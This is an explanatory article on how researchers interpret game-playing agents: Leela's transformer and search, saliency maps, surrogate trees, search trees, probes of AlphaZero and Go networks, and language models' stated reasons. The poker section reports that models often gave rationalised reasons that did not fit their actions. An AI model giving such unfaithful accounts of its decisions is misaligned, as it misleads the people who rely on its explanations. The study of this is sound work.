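# Explaining a game-playing agent's decisions from its internal representations

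## What there is to explain inside a game-playing agent

A game-playing agent is a computer program that repeatedly observes the position in a game and chooses a move, meaning one player's single turn. Many strong agents for chess, Go and Hex, a game in which two players race to build a chain across a board, rely on a neural network, which is a long sequence of arithmetic steps whose constants come from training rather than from a programmer. In an older chess program, a programmer could point to the line of code that gave a bonus for a safe king, but a trained network has no such line. Researchers can, however, record all the many numbers a network computes while choosing a move, change some of them, and see whether the move changes. The field that tries to explain a network's behaviour this way is called mechanistic interpretability. Board games have become a popular way to test its methods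 because people can often check independently which move was right and why.

### From a position to a move

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the game-playing agent whose internals researchers have studied most often. It is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Leela's newer networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they process the 64 squares of the board instead of a sequence of words or word fragments. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes and defends this design.

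The network receives a list of numbers for each square. Twelve of them record which piece stands there, one for each type and colour, so at most one of the twelve is 1 and the rest are 0. Others give castling rights and the pieces that stood on the square in the seven preceding positions. The board always appears from the side of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn the game separately for White and Black.

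In one much-studied version, the network then converts each square's list into a longer one of 768 numbers and passes all 64 lists through 15 layers. Each layer begins with attention, which carries information between squares. Each of the layer's 24 attention heads computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information the first square takes from the second. A feed-forward step then updates each square's list separately. The resulting numbers, called activations, change with the position, whereas the network's parameters stay fixed after training. Each layer outputs 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations.

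Researchers call a pattern of activations an internal representation when it carries information about something, such as a threat to the king or the square where a rook may land later. But a network can encode information that plays no part in its output, as Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, their study of a Hex agent. Much of the work in this field goes into finding out which patterns affect the output.

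After the last layer comes the policy, the rule that gives each legal move a probability. From each square's final activations Leela derives two vectors, *a* for the square as the start of a move and *b* for the square as its destination. The score of a move from square *s* to square *t* is their product:

score(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *b*ₜ

All pairs together make a 64 × 64 table of scores (pawn promotions need some extra machinery). The network strikes out the illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities with the softmax function, in which the sum runs over all legal moves:

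P(*m*) = exp(score(*m*)) / Σ exp(score(*m*′))

The score of a knight move depends directly on only two squares, the one the knight leaves and the one it reaches. Information about anything else that bears on the move, such as a pinned pawn or an exposed king, has to reach those two squares through attention before the last layer ends, so a researcher can look for it there. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations inside the network also correspond to their squares in meaningful ways, and that information about a move tends to be stored on the squares the move involves. The network's design doesn't guarantee this, because attention could just as well store information about the king on an empty square in the far corner.

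The same layers feed a second output, the value estimate, which predicts how the game will end. It consists of three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. Subtracting the loss probability from the win probability gives a single number for how good the position is. The network pools information from all 64 squares to compute the value estimate, so it isn't tied to particular squares the way a move's score is.

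### The search around the network

In tournament play the network does not choose alone. Leela surrounds it with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries out lines of play before the engine commits to a move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how it works. The search walks again and again down a tree of possible continuations, and at each position it follows the move *a* with the highest

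Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + N(*a*))

P(*a*) is the policy's probability for the move. N(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried that move, and N is the total for all moves in the position. Q(*a*) is the average value of the positions found beyond the move, and c sets the weight of the second term. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search passes the value back up the path, reversing its sign at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

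This can lead the search away from the policy's preferred move, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose c is 2 and there have been 100 visits in total. One move has probability 0.50, 79 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 2 × 0.50 × 10/80 = 0.225. Another has probability 0.05, four visits and an average value of 0.30, so its score is 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.50. The search tries the second move next, and if its average value stays that high, it will eventually have more visits than the first.

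The search tree shows that the engine chose a move because the line that followed came out well, but it doesn't explain why the positions in that line got the values they did. The probabilities and nearly all the values in the tree come from the network, since the search itself scores only finished games. Explaining the move through the tree therefore means explaining the network's outputs for several hundred positions instead of one.

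Search also shapes the network during training. Leela's training games come from self-play, and for each position the policy learns to reproduce the share of visits that the search gave each move, while the value estimate learns to predict the game's result. The policy must therefore produce in one pass an answer that took the search hundreds of evaluations. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot that played from the policy alone, with a slightly smaller Leela network, and held ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess site Lichess, short of the best humans but far beyond most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues put a policy of this kind on the same site and got ratings between 2099 and 2306, though their bots chose the first five moves of each game partly at random. At either level, a single pass through 15 layers produces moves that most human players could find only by thinking ahead, and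 how it does so is a large part of what there is to explain.

### Which Leela?

The Leela project has released many networks, and the published studies do not all examine the same one. Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues study T82, which has 768 numbers per square and 24 heads per layer. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) study BT4, a newer and stronger network that also has 15 layers but has 1,024 numbers per square and 32 heads per layer. The number of an attention head identified in T82 cannot be used to find a matching head in BT4. The two networks may well have learned similar things, but researchers have to check, and Lin and colleagues list studying only BT4 among the limits of their work.

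Even the T82 studies use slightly different versions of the network. Jenner and colleagues wanted to alter positions, for instance by adding a pawn, and it would have been hard to invent a believable game history for each altered board. They retrained the network to play without the preceding positions and found that it kept its strength. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original network, which takes the preceding positions as input.

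These studies mostly leave out the search to focus on what happens inside the network, but the search can change which move the engine plays. Sandmann and colleagues took puzzles in which the policy's first choice is wrong and switched the search back on. With enough search, the engine found the right move. In such positions, even a perfectly accurate account of the policy's choice would not explain the move the engine played.

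"Without search" is ambiguous. An agent can play the policy's top move, or it can run the network on the position after each legal move and pick the move with the best value estimate. Monroe and colleagues tried both methods with a single Leela network and measured ratings of 2374 and 2466, respectively, on Elo, the standard chess rating scale. The second method took about twenty times as much computation. Most of the explanations in the Leela studies are of the first kind of agent.

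Sokoban is a one-person puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and a careless early push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have therefore looked for plans inside agents trained on Sokoban.

A language model plays by taking the list of moves so far as text and writing the next one. Its input doesn't include the board, yet Jenner and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on lists of Othello or chess moves tracked the board internally.

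### A good reason and the real one

An explanation of a decision states what in the position and in the agent's computation led it to choose this move over others. The explanation is plausible if a competent player would accept the reason it gives, and faithful if it describes what produced the move.

In a knight fork, a knight attacks two pieces at once and wins one of them on the next turn. A network might play the fork because it computes the coming capture. Jenner and colleagues point out that it might instead have learned that a certain geometric arrangement of pieces tends to go well, and play the fork without computing anything about the next turn. The explanation "It attacked the king and the queen in order to win the queen" is equally plausible in both cases, but it is faithful only if the network computed the capture.

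Plausible explanations are easy to produce, because good moves usually have good reasons and a strong player can supply them for any good move, even one chosen at random. A faithful explanation can be disappointing, since the network may have played a brilliant move because it favours captures in positions of that kind. An explanation can also be only partly faithful, as when a researcher describes one attention head correctly but leaves out most of what else contributed to the decision.

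### Why the reasons matter if the play is good

Lovering and colleagues argue that how an agent wins matters, because good performance can hide flaws. They add that results alone do not show whether a system is right for the right reasons or how it will behave in new situations. Their example is the ladder in Go, a long chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps running. People learn ladders as beginners, but AlphaZero, despite its strength, appeared unable to follow one to its end. In the fork example, the network that relies on shape will do fine until it meets a position that has the shape but no capture.

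Watching an agent's moves more closely is of limited help, because one move can serve several aims. In Hex, for example, a bridge is a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner fills the other and the pieces connect. In the Hex study, Lovering and colleagues built boards on which the agent had to answer in this way or lose, and by the end of training it did so. But on every one of those boards the opponent was also about to complete a winning chain, so, as they acknowledge, an agent that merely blocks chains would make the same replies. The two aims call for different moves on a board where no chain is close to completion.

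Many of an agent's actions cannot be undone, which makes uncertainty about its reasons harder to accept. A piece in Hex stays where it is placed, a cornered box in Sokoban ends the attempt, and a chess player who gives up a knight for nothing usually loses. Anyone who wants to prevent such a move needs to know the reason for it beforehand, because the outcome reveals a bad reason too late. Lovering and colleagues noted in 2022 that people were already applying systems of this type outside games, and they tie understanding decisions to accountability. They acknowledge that an adversary can exploit a weakness once it is public, but argue that this makes finding and fixing it more urgent, which is persuasive as long as someone does fix it.

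Jenner and colleagues present a chess puzzle that shows why it is difficult to explain an agent's decision. It is White's turn, and the only winning move is knight to g6, where a black pawn takes the knight. Leela's policy gives that move more than half of its probability in one pass, with no search. A decent player who studies the position will soon work out why the move is good. That explanation may or may not also describe why the network chose the move, and the move alone is not enough to tell.

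## What actions, saliency maps and stated reasons can show

Researchers can learn a lot about an agent's decisions without looking inside its network. The simplest method is to change the position and see whether the move changes. For the knight fork, a researcher could set up boards where the fork has the usual shape but wins nothing. A network that stops forking there must respond in some way to whether the capture works. The test doesn't show how it does so, and it depends on the researcher thinking of the right boards. Several other methods also need little more than the agent's inputs and outputs, and for some questions they are enough.

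### Which parts of the input matter

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of the input to which an agent's output is most sensitive. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the current frame and record the score *z* it gives each action.
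2. Choose a point in the frame and blur the area around it.
3. Run the network on the blurred frame and record the new scores *z*′.
4. Compute the saliency of the point, S = ½ Σ (*z* − *z*′)², where the sum runs over all actions.
5. Repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down, then colour the frame by the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that blurring the ball in Pong lowers the score for "up" from 2.0 to 1.0, raises the score for "down" from 0.5 to 0.9, and leaves the score for "stay" at 0.1. The saliency at the ball is ½ (1.0² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.58. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur over a grey square because a square would add edges and colours, while a blur only makes the ball's location less certain. Applying the same steps to the value estimate gives a second map.

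Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the saliency maps suggested that, as the ball approached, the agent's scores depended on little besides the position of its own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works against this one predictable opponent.

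That may be right, but the agent also carries a memory from earlier frames, and the procedure blurs only the current frame. The map would look much the same if the agent were following the ball from memory. When the researchers shrank the memory's activations by 1%, the scores changed most just before the ball met the paddle. This fits the memory explanation at least as well, although the researchers warn that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

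In another experiment, where they knew the answer in advance, the researchers trained agents to copy an expert's moves and hid the expert's choice in a few extra pixels at the top of the screen. Control agents got random pixels instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly and showed that the agents given hints were sensitive to the hint pixels. Saliency maps are good at revealing that an agent depends on something it shouldn't. They can also reveal that an agent ignores something important. In Ms. Pac-Man, partly trained agents were insensitive to the ghosts, which led the researchers to check the rewards and notice that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

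Board games allow a cleaner change than a blur, since a researcher can remove a piece from the board. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) did this with Stockfish, a leading chess engine. In one of the paper's positions, Stockfish plays a bishop to b6. The bishop attacks Black's rook and queen from there, and a white knight on a4 protects it. Removing White's queen changes the value of every move, so earlier methods mark the queen as important even though it has no part in the tactic. They also mark a black pawn on c6, because removing it makes a different bishop move attractive.

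Puri and colleagues wanted a map for the chosen move alone. They turn the values of all moves into shares with the softmax function and measure Δp, the drop in the chosen move's share when the piece disappears. They then measure D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the shares of the other moves before and after. The two combine as follows:

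K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In an invented example, removing the knight cuts the bishop move's share from 0.60 to 0.10 but barely changes the other moves' relative shares, so D is 0.25, K is 0.8 and the knight's saliency is 0.62. If removing the pawn causes the same drop but changes the other moves' relative shares much more, with D at 4, the pawn's saliency is only 0.29. If removing the queen lowers all values equally, Δp and the queen's saliency are both zero.

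These maps agreed more closely than earlier ones with three strong players' judgments of which pieces were important in 100 puzzles. Players who saw the maps solved 72% of a set of puzzles, compared with 57% for players who saw no map. Both results show that the maps are plausible, but Stockfish may have chosen the move through a calculation in which other pieces mattered.

### Testing the story behind a map

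A bright patch on a saliency map easily suggests an explanation of what the agent is doing. To see how often researchers tested such explanations, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

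Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests on two Atari games. The games could never produce a blurred frame, so the network's response to one may mean little. They instead used a version of the games whose internal state they could edit, so that every altered screen was a proper game screen. They also asked for each claim to be stated in a testable form that names the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour.

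In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, so people had inferred that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, the highlighted patch should move with the tunnel. When researchers shifted the wall sideways, the patch weakened if the tunnel moved left and strengthened if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

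The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, perhaps because the agent used the score to keep track of where it was in a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed score to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers at intervals, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Over the first 1,000 steps, averaged across 50 runs, these changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, while the saliency of the score stayed close to what it was with the normal display. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but they didn't show which changes to it would reduce the reward.

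Measurements over 1,000 frames of Amidar didn't support another impression from the saliency maps, that enemies were brighter when they were close to the player, as they would be if the agent were watching for danger. The correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

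Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but can't explain behaviour on their own. They tested only two games and one kind of agent. The Breakout result could mean that the map was misleading, or that the agent had learned about tunnels only in the places where it usually digs them. Either way, the map doesn't support the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels.

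*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most saliency experiments on agents use Atari games and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that researchers have mainly used saliency maps for exploratory analysis, and proposes systematically measuring how the maps change during training.

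Explanation methods are hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network's decisions. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, observe that Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps only in the experiment where they had planted the answer. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a program in which every step is known and gradients can flow from the screen back to the machine's memory. The program matched the reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tried. Researchers can now test an explanation method on a complex machine that they fully understand, although success on a console wouldn't prove that the method works on an agent.

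*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that the results of saliency map tests depend on the size of the image patch removed and on what replaces it. Researchers face the same choices when they test saliency maps on a game screen.

### Imitating the agent with a simpler model

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that researchers fit to an agent's actions. It may be a short program or a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. It can summarise behaviour across thousands of positions, whereas a saliency map covers one at a time.

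Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, fitted decision trees to the behavior of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms. They recorded what the agent did, fitted a tree to the record, and let the tree act. They then recorded what the agent would have done in the situations the tree had reached, added those actions to the data, and refitted the tree. To explain a particular action, they traced its path through the tree's questions from top to bottom and had a language model put that path into plain English.

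The trees helped a language model identify an agent's strategy when its current move did not reveal it. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble, and others cleared rubble as soon as they found it. In certain situations both kinds made the same move and differed only on the next. When the agent was an explorer, the model never identified its strategy from the current situation alone, because it assumed that any sensible agent would clear rubble first. With the path from the tree, it succeeded in 90% of cases, because the tree reflected how the agent behaved in other situations.

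Zhang and colleagues also found that a language model can predict an action correctly for the wrong reason. One type of agent ignored victims and rubble and followed a set route. The model predicted this agent's next action correctly in about two-thirds of cases when given a sample of its past actions, but it never identified why the agent took that action.

The same problem affects surrogates. In an invented example, an agent trains on 10,000 mazes in which the exit is always in the room with a lamp. Policy A heads for the exit and policy B heads for the lamp, so they make the same moves in all of these mazes. A tree fitted to either policy can match 100% of its moves with the rule "if the exit is to the left, go left" or "if the lamp is to the left, go left". The data doesn't favour either rule, so the choice may depend on the order in which the fitting program processes the columns. In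 a new maze with the lamp on the left and the exit on the right, policy A goes right and policy B goes left, so a tree that matched both policies in training is now wrong about one of them.

Testing on the new kind of maze would have revealed the difference, but someone would have had to suspect the lamp already to think of that test. High agreement on actions is still useful, because a surrogate that gets the moves wrong can't be a full account of the agent. But it isn't enough to show that the surrogate and the agent choose for the same reasons.

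A surrogate can also only express reasons that its vocabulary covers. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) write chess tactics as logical rules. Their rule for a fork requires that the moved piece attack two different squares. They fitted such rules to 1,297 moves by human beginners, and the fitted rules imitated the beginners better than random play did. The fork rule doesn't include a capture, so it can't distinguish a network that plays forks by recognizing their shape from one that computes the capture.

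### Search trees and expected outcomes

When an agent searches before it moves, its search tree is already an explanation. The tree has an advantage over saliency maps and surrogates because it is part of what produced the decision. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied whether people can use such trees to find an agent's mistakes. Their agent plays a two-player strategy game that they built on StarCraft 2. Every 30 seconds, each side buys buildings that produce soldiers in one of two lanes, and the soldiers march on the enemy's bases.

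The agent searches two rounds ahead. It considers 20 of its own options against 10 of the opponent's in the first round, then 5 against 3 in the second, which gives up to 3,000 predicted positions. One network predicts how the battlefield will look after each round, and another estimates the chance of winning. A person can't check the whole tree but can check single steps. Five people who had built the system spent about four hours reviewing 13 games the agent had lost, looking mainly at moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped.

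Some of the agent's predictions broke the rules of the game. In one, a badly damaged base regained health, which can't happen. In another, the number of soldiers predicted for the bottom lane depended on what the players bought for the top lane. In a third, the opponent had a type of soldier that it had no building to produce. These faults were specific enough for Lam and colleagues to suggest where the agent needed more training.

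A chess engine such as Leela makes fewer errors of this kind, because its search applies the exact rules of chess and never predicts an impossible board. Its network's policy or value estimate can still be wrong, but a slightly wrong value is much harder to spot than a base that repairs itself.

Researchers can also simulate the consequences of a move for an agent that doesn't search. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, did so for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for Europe but often do better by cooperating. To explain an action *a*, they fix that action, let the other players follow their own policies, and simulate the next turn *k* times. The expected result for player *j* is an average over the simulations:

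U*ⱼ*(*a*) ≈ (1/*k*) Σ [ *rⱼ* + γ V*ⱼ* ]

Here *rⱼ* is the reward that player *j* receives that turn, V*ⱼ* is the value estimate for the player's new position, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The explanation lists these figures for all seven players, along with the most common replies. A separate set of simulations, with no action fixed, shows which players tend to do well or badly together. In one example, Austria attacks Venice and helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople. The figures indicate that these moves are friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy.

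This forecast helps someone who wants to know what a move is likely to do. It doesn't establish why the agent chose the move, because the Diplomacy agent's network produces the action without running these simulations. The move may be good for Turkey even if the network computed nothing about Turkey's prospects. The forecast also depends on the value estimates and on assumptions about how the other players will act.

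### Reasons that a language model writes

Unlike a chess network, a language model can write a reason for its move in words. But the same computation produces both the reason and the move, one word fragment at a time, and training may have rewarded reasons that sound convincing. If the reason comes first, it can influence the move, since each new fragment depends on the text so far. But the activations may already have favoured the move before the model began writing the reason.

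*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasons language models stated for their actions in Texas Hold'em poker. Six models from 2025, several of them small versions, played against each other and against five players with fixed strategies. Before each action, the model wrote a short reason and a structured record of its decision. The researchers then audited 2,427 decisions in two ways. A fixed set of rules checked for contradictions and missing claims, and language models acting as judges compared each reason with the action and with facts such as the estimated chance of winning. Either method could label a reason "rationalised", meaning that it was contradictory or implausible, or left out something that mattered to the decision.

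The judges labelled 43% of all reasons as rationalised, and the rules labelled 21%. The rate rose once the first shared cards were on the table:

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, by judges | Rationalised, by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

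The judges labelled 77% of risky actions as rationalised, against 38% of other actions. Every risky action counted as rationalised under the rules, which suggests that the risk category and the rules overlap, so the judges' figures are the better evidence here. The rate also varied by model, from 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 55% for GPT-4.1-mini. These rates may not hold for newer models.

The audits measure whether a reason fits the action and the facts of the hand, but a reason can fit both and still be unfaithful. A model that calls out of habit and cites the correct odds would pass, even though the odds didn't cause the call. The audits can also reject a faithful reason. If a model misjudges its odds, calls because of the mistake and reports the mistaken odds, it has given its real reason but would probably fail. Wang and colleagues describe the rules as a reference point, not as the truth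 about an explanation. The percentages are best read as the share of reasons that don't fit the action or the facts, and some of the reasons that pass may still be unfaithful.

The models also kept profiles of their opponents, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. When the researchers raised or lowered the aggressiveness score, the model's action changed in 26% of cases, and 89% of those changes went in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the profiles influence play, which a written reason alone can't provide. The profiles are notes in the model's input, unlike the beliefs that other researchers read from a model's activations.

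### Matching the explanation to the question

| Kind of explanation | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on altered positions | Would the agent still play this if the position were different? | How does the network detect the difference? |
| Saliency map | Which parts of this input is the output sensitive to? | What does the network compute from those parts? |
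| Surrogate model | Which simple rules reproduce the agent's moves in familiar situations? | Does the agent use those rules, and will they hold in new situations? |
| Search tree | Which line of play led the agent to prefer this move? | Why did the network give those positions those values? |
| Expected outcomes | What is the move likely to bring each player? | Did those consequences play any part in the choice? |
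| Stated reason | What justification does the model offer, and does it fit the facts of the game? | Did that justification produce the move? |

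## Reading a known concept from the network with a probe

A saliency map can show that a chess network's output is sensitive to the squares around the king, but not whether the network represents the fact that the king is in check. To test for this, researchers pick a concept, which is a property of the position that a person can define and verify, and train a small model called a probe to predict it from the network's activations, the numbers computed inside it. If the probe succeeds on positions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the concept in a form that a small model can use.

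### How to build a probe

The researcher first writes the concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For the bishop pair in chess, the function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as the difference between the players' pawn counts, take many values. A concept can also concern the future, and researchers have fitted probes for upcoming moves in chess and for plans in Sokoban.

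The researcher then runs this function on many thousands of positions to get the correct answers, runs the network on the same positions, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher fits the probe on most of these positions, keeping the network's parameters fixed, and tests it on the rest.

Most probes are linear, which means that they compute a weighted sum:

g(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*

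Here *z* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability:

P(concept present) = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

In an invented example, a layer has only three activations, 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0, and the probe has weights 1.5, 0 and −0.4 and a constant of −1.0. The sum is 3.0 + 0 − 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69. Fitting the probe means finding the weights and constant that bring its predictions closest to the correct answers.

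A probe can score well on the held-back positions even if training taught the network nothing related to the concept. The concept depends only on the position, which is the network's input, so the input already contains everything needed to work it out. The network can only rearrange this information, sometimes in a way that lets a weighted sum pick up the concept. Researchers therefore fit a second probe to the raw input and a third to an untrained network with random parameters. Even an untrained network can spread the input over many more numbers, which may make a concept easier to read. If the probe on the trained network scores much better than both, training has changed what the network computes in a way that relates to the concept.

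### Why 95% accuracy can mean little

Suppose the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move in 50 of 1,000 test positions. A probe that ignores the activations and always outputs "no" is right in 950 positions, an accuracy of 95%. Another probe detects 40 of the 50 threats and raises 40 false alarms in the other 950 positions. It is right in 40 + 910 = 950 positions, so its accuracy is also 95%, although it has clearly found information about the threats in the activations.

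The usual remedy is to use equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. The probe that always outputs "no" then has an accuracy of 50%. The other probe gets 80% of the threats and 95.8% of the remaining positions right, which averages to 87.9%. Researchers often double the accuracy and subtract 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. The two probes then score 0 and 0.76.

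Balancing the set hides how often the better probe's "yes" answers are wrong in ordinary positions, which matters for explaining a single move. In those positions, 40 of its 80 "yes" answers are false, so when it answers "yes" in an actual game, the chance that there is a mate threat on the board is only 50%.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so its network did not have to represent the concepts that people use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested for these concepts by fitting probes at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

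Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that scored positions with formulas written by programmers. It combines formulas for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features into a total score. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own. These include forks, pins and many features of pawn structure, according to the longer first version of the study, which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues released in 2021.

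The positions came from 100,000 human games. Each probe learned from between 50,000 and 100,000 positions, and the researchers balanced the sets for yes-or-no concepts. Each of the network's 20 layers outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to fit accidents in the data. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. They scored yes-or-no concepts on the rescaled accuracy above. For the others they used

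r² = 1 − Σ (*c* − *g*)² / Σ (*c* − *c̄*)²

where *c* is the true value, *g* the probe's prediction and *c̄* the average value in the test set. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

For each concept, the researchers plotted the scores in what they call a what-when-where plot. One axis is the layer, the other is the training step, and each point is the score of a probe fitted at that layer and step. Layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is the untrained network, so both controls lie along the edges. Because the test positions never change, any difference between points must come from the network.

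For many concepts the scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network they typically climbed through the early layers and levelled off at about layer 10. The probe for Stockfish's total score, for instance, reached an r² above 0.75 after 10 layers from 64,000 steps onwards. Some of the climb occurs because each of the network's computations combines only neighbouring squares. The network therefore needs several layers to follow a bishop's move across the board, and a capture by a distant piece becomes readable in a later layer than one by a nearby piece. The score for whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move rose all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network computes the consequences of an opponent's possible moves without search.

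A second training run gave very similar plots. As a check that didn't involve probes, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude sense of material, that the version at 32,000 had a solid sense of it, and that the next version differed mainly in its understanding of king safety. The concepts became useful for predicting the network's value estimate in roughly the same order.

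Pawn concepts were the hardest to read, and the scores for a few concepts stayed near zero everywhere. The low scores may come from the probes. There are more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, so information about them may be spread over many activations, and the penalty on weights discourages a probe from using them all. The probes also read Stockfish's overall score for threats rather poorly, although they did well on specific threats, such as a possible capture of the queen. AlphaZero may detect the same threats but value them differently.

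For threats and material, the probe's score on the trained network peaked in an early layer and then fell. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network discards this information after using it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, a researcher who probed only the last layer would miss it.

The researchers also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of them its prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formulas don't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured, because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formulas. AlphaZero's network evaluates positions without this step. The probe seems to have picked up the coming capture, and its error came from this difference between the two programs.

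### Concepts from players' comments

Stockfish's formulas cover only what programmers managed to write down. Go players also talk about good shape, influence and *sente* (roughly, the initiative), which are hard to turn into rules. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) instead takes its labels from 458,182 comments that volunteer reviewers wrote on 9,524 of other people's games. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, a position counted as positive if the comment on it contained the term. Sixty words that aren't Go terms served as a control. For comparison, the researchers also wrote rules to detect a few patterns on the board itself, such as a wall, defined as four adjacent stones of one colour in a row.

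They probed two networks, one trained to imitate recorded games and one, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning, as AlphaZero was. Most comments don't contain any given term, so accuracy would have been misleading. They instead used ROC AUC, which measures how often a probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the term than to a random one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

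The Go terms averaged 0.68 for the imitating network and 0.70 for ELF OpenGo. "Pincer", a kind of attack near a corner, scored 0.91 in both, while "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move, scored 0.69 and 0.73. The terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitating network than from an untrained copy. But one control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues think such words are predictable because they tend to occur alongside particular Go terms. If so, a probe can score well on a label that isn't a Go concept.

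The patterns detected by rules averaged 0.96 and 0.98. Much of the gap is due to the comments, in which reviewers mention things that never happened in the game and often leave out an atari that both players can see. Even a network that represented every atari perfectly would get a mediocre score against labels taken from these comments.

The probes read the rule-based patterns best from early layers and the commentators' terms best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the later layers hold abstractions similar to those in the comments. The result could also arise because commentators mostly write about what matters for the next move, and the later layers are closest to the choice of move.

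### When probes and play disagree

A probe can't show whether an agent can act on a concept, so Lovering and colleagues paired probes with their win-or-lose Hex boards. They covered nine patterns, including the bridge. For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards for the probes, some with the pattern and some with the same number of pieces placed at random.

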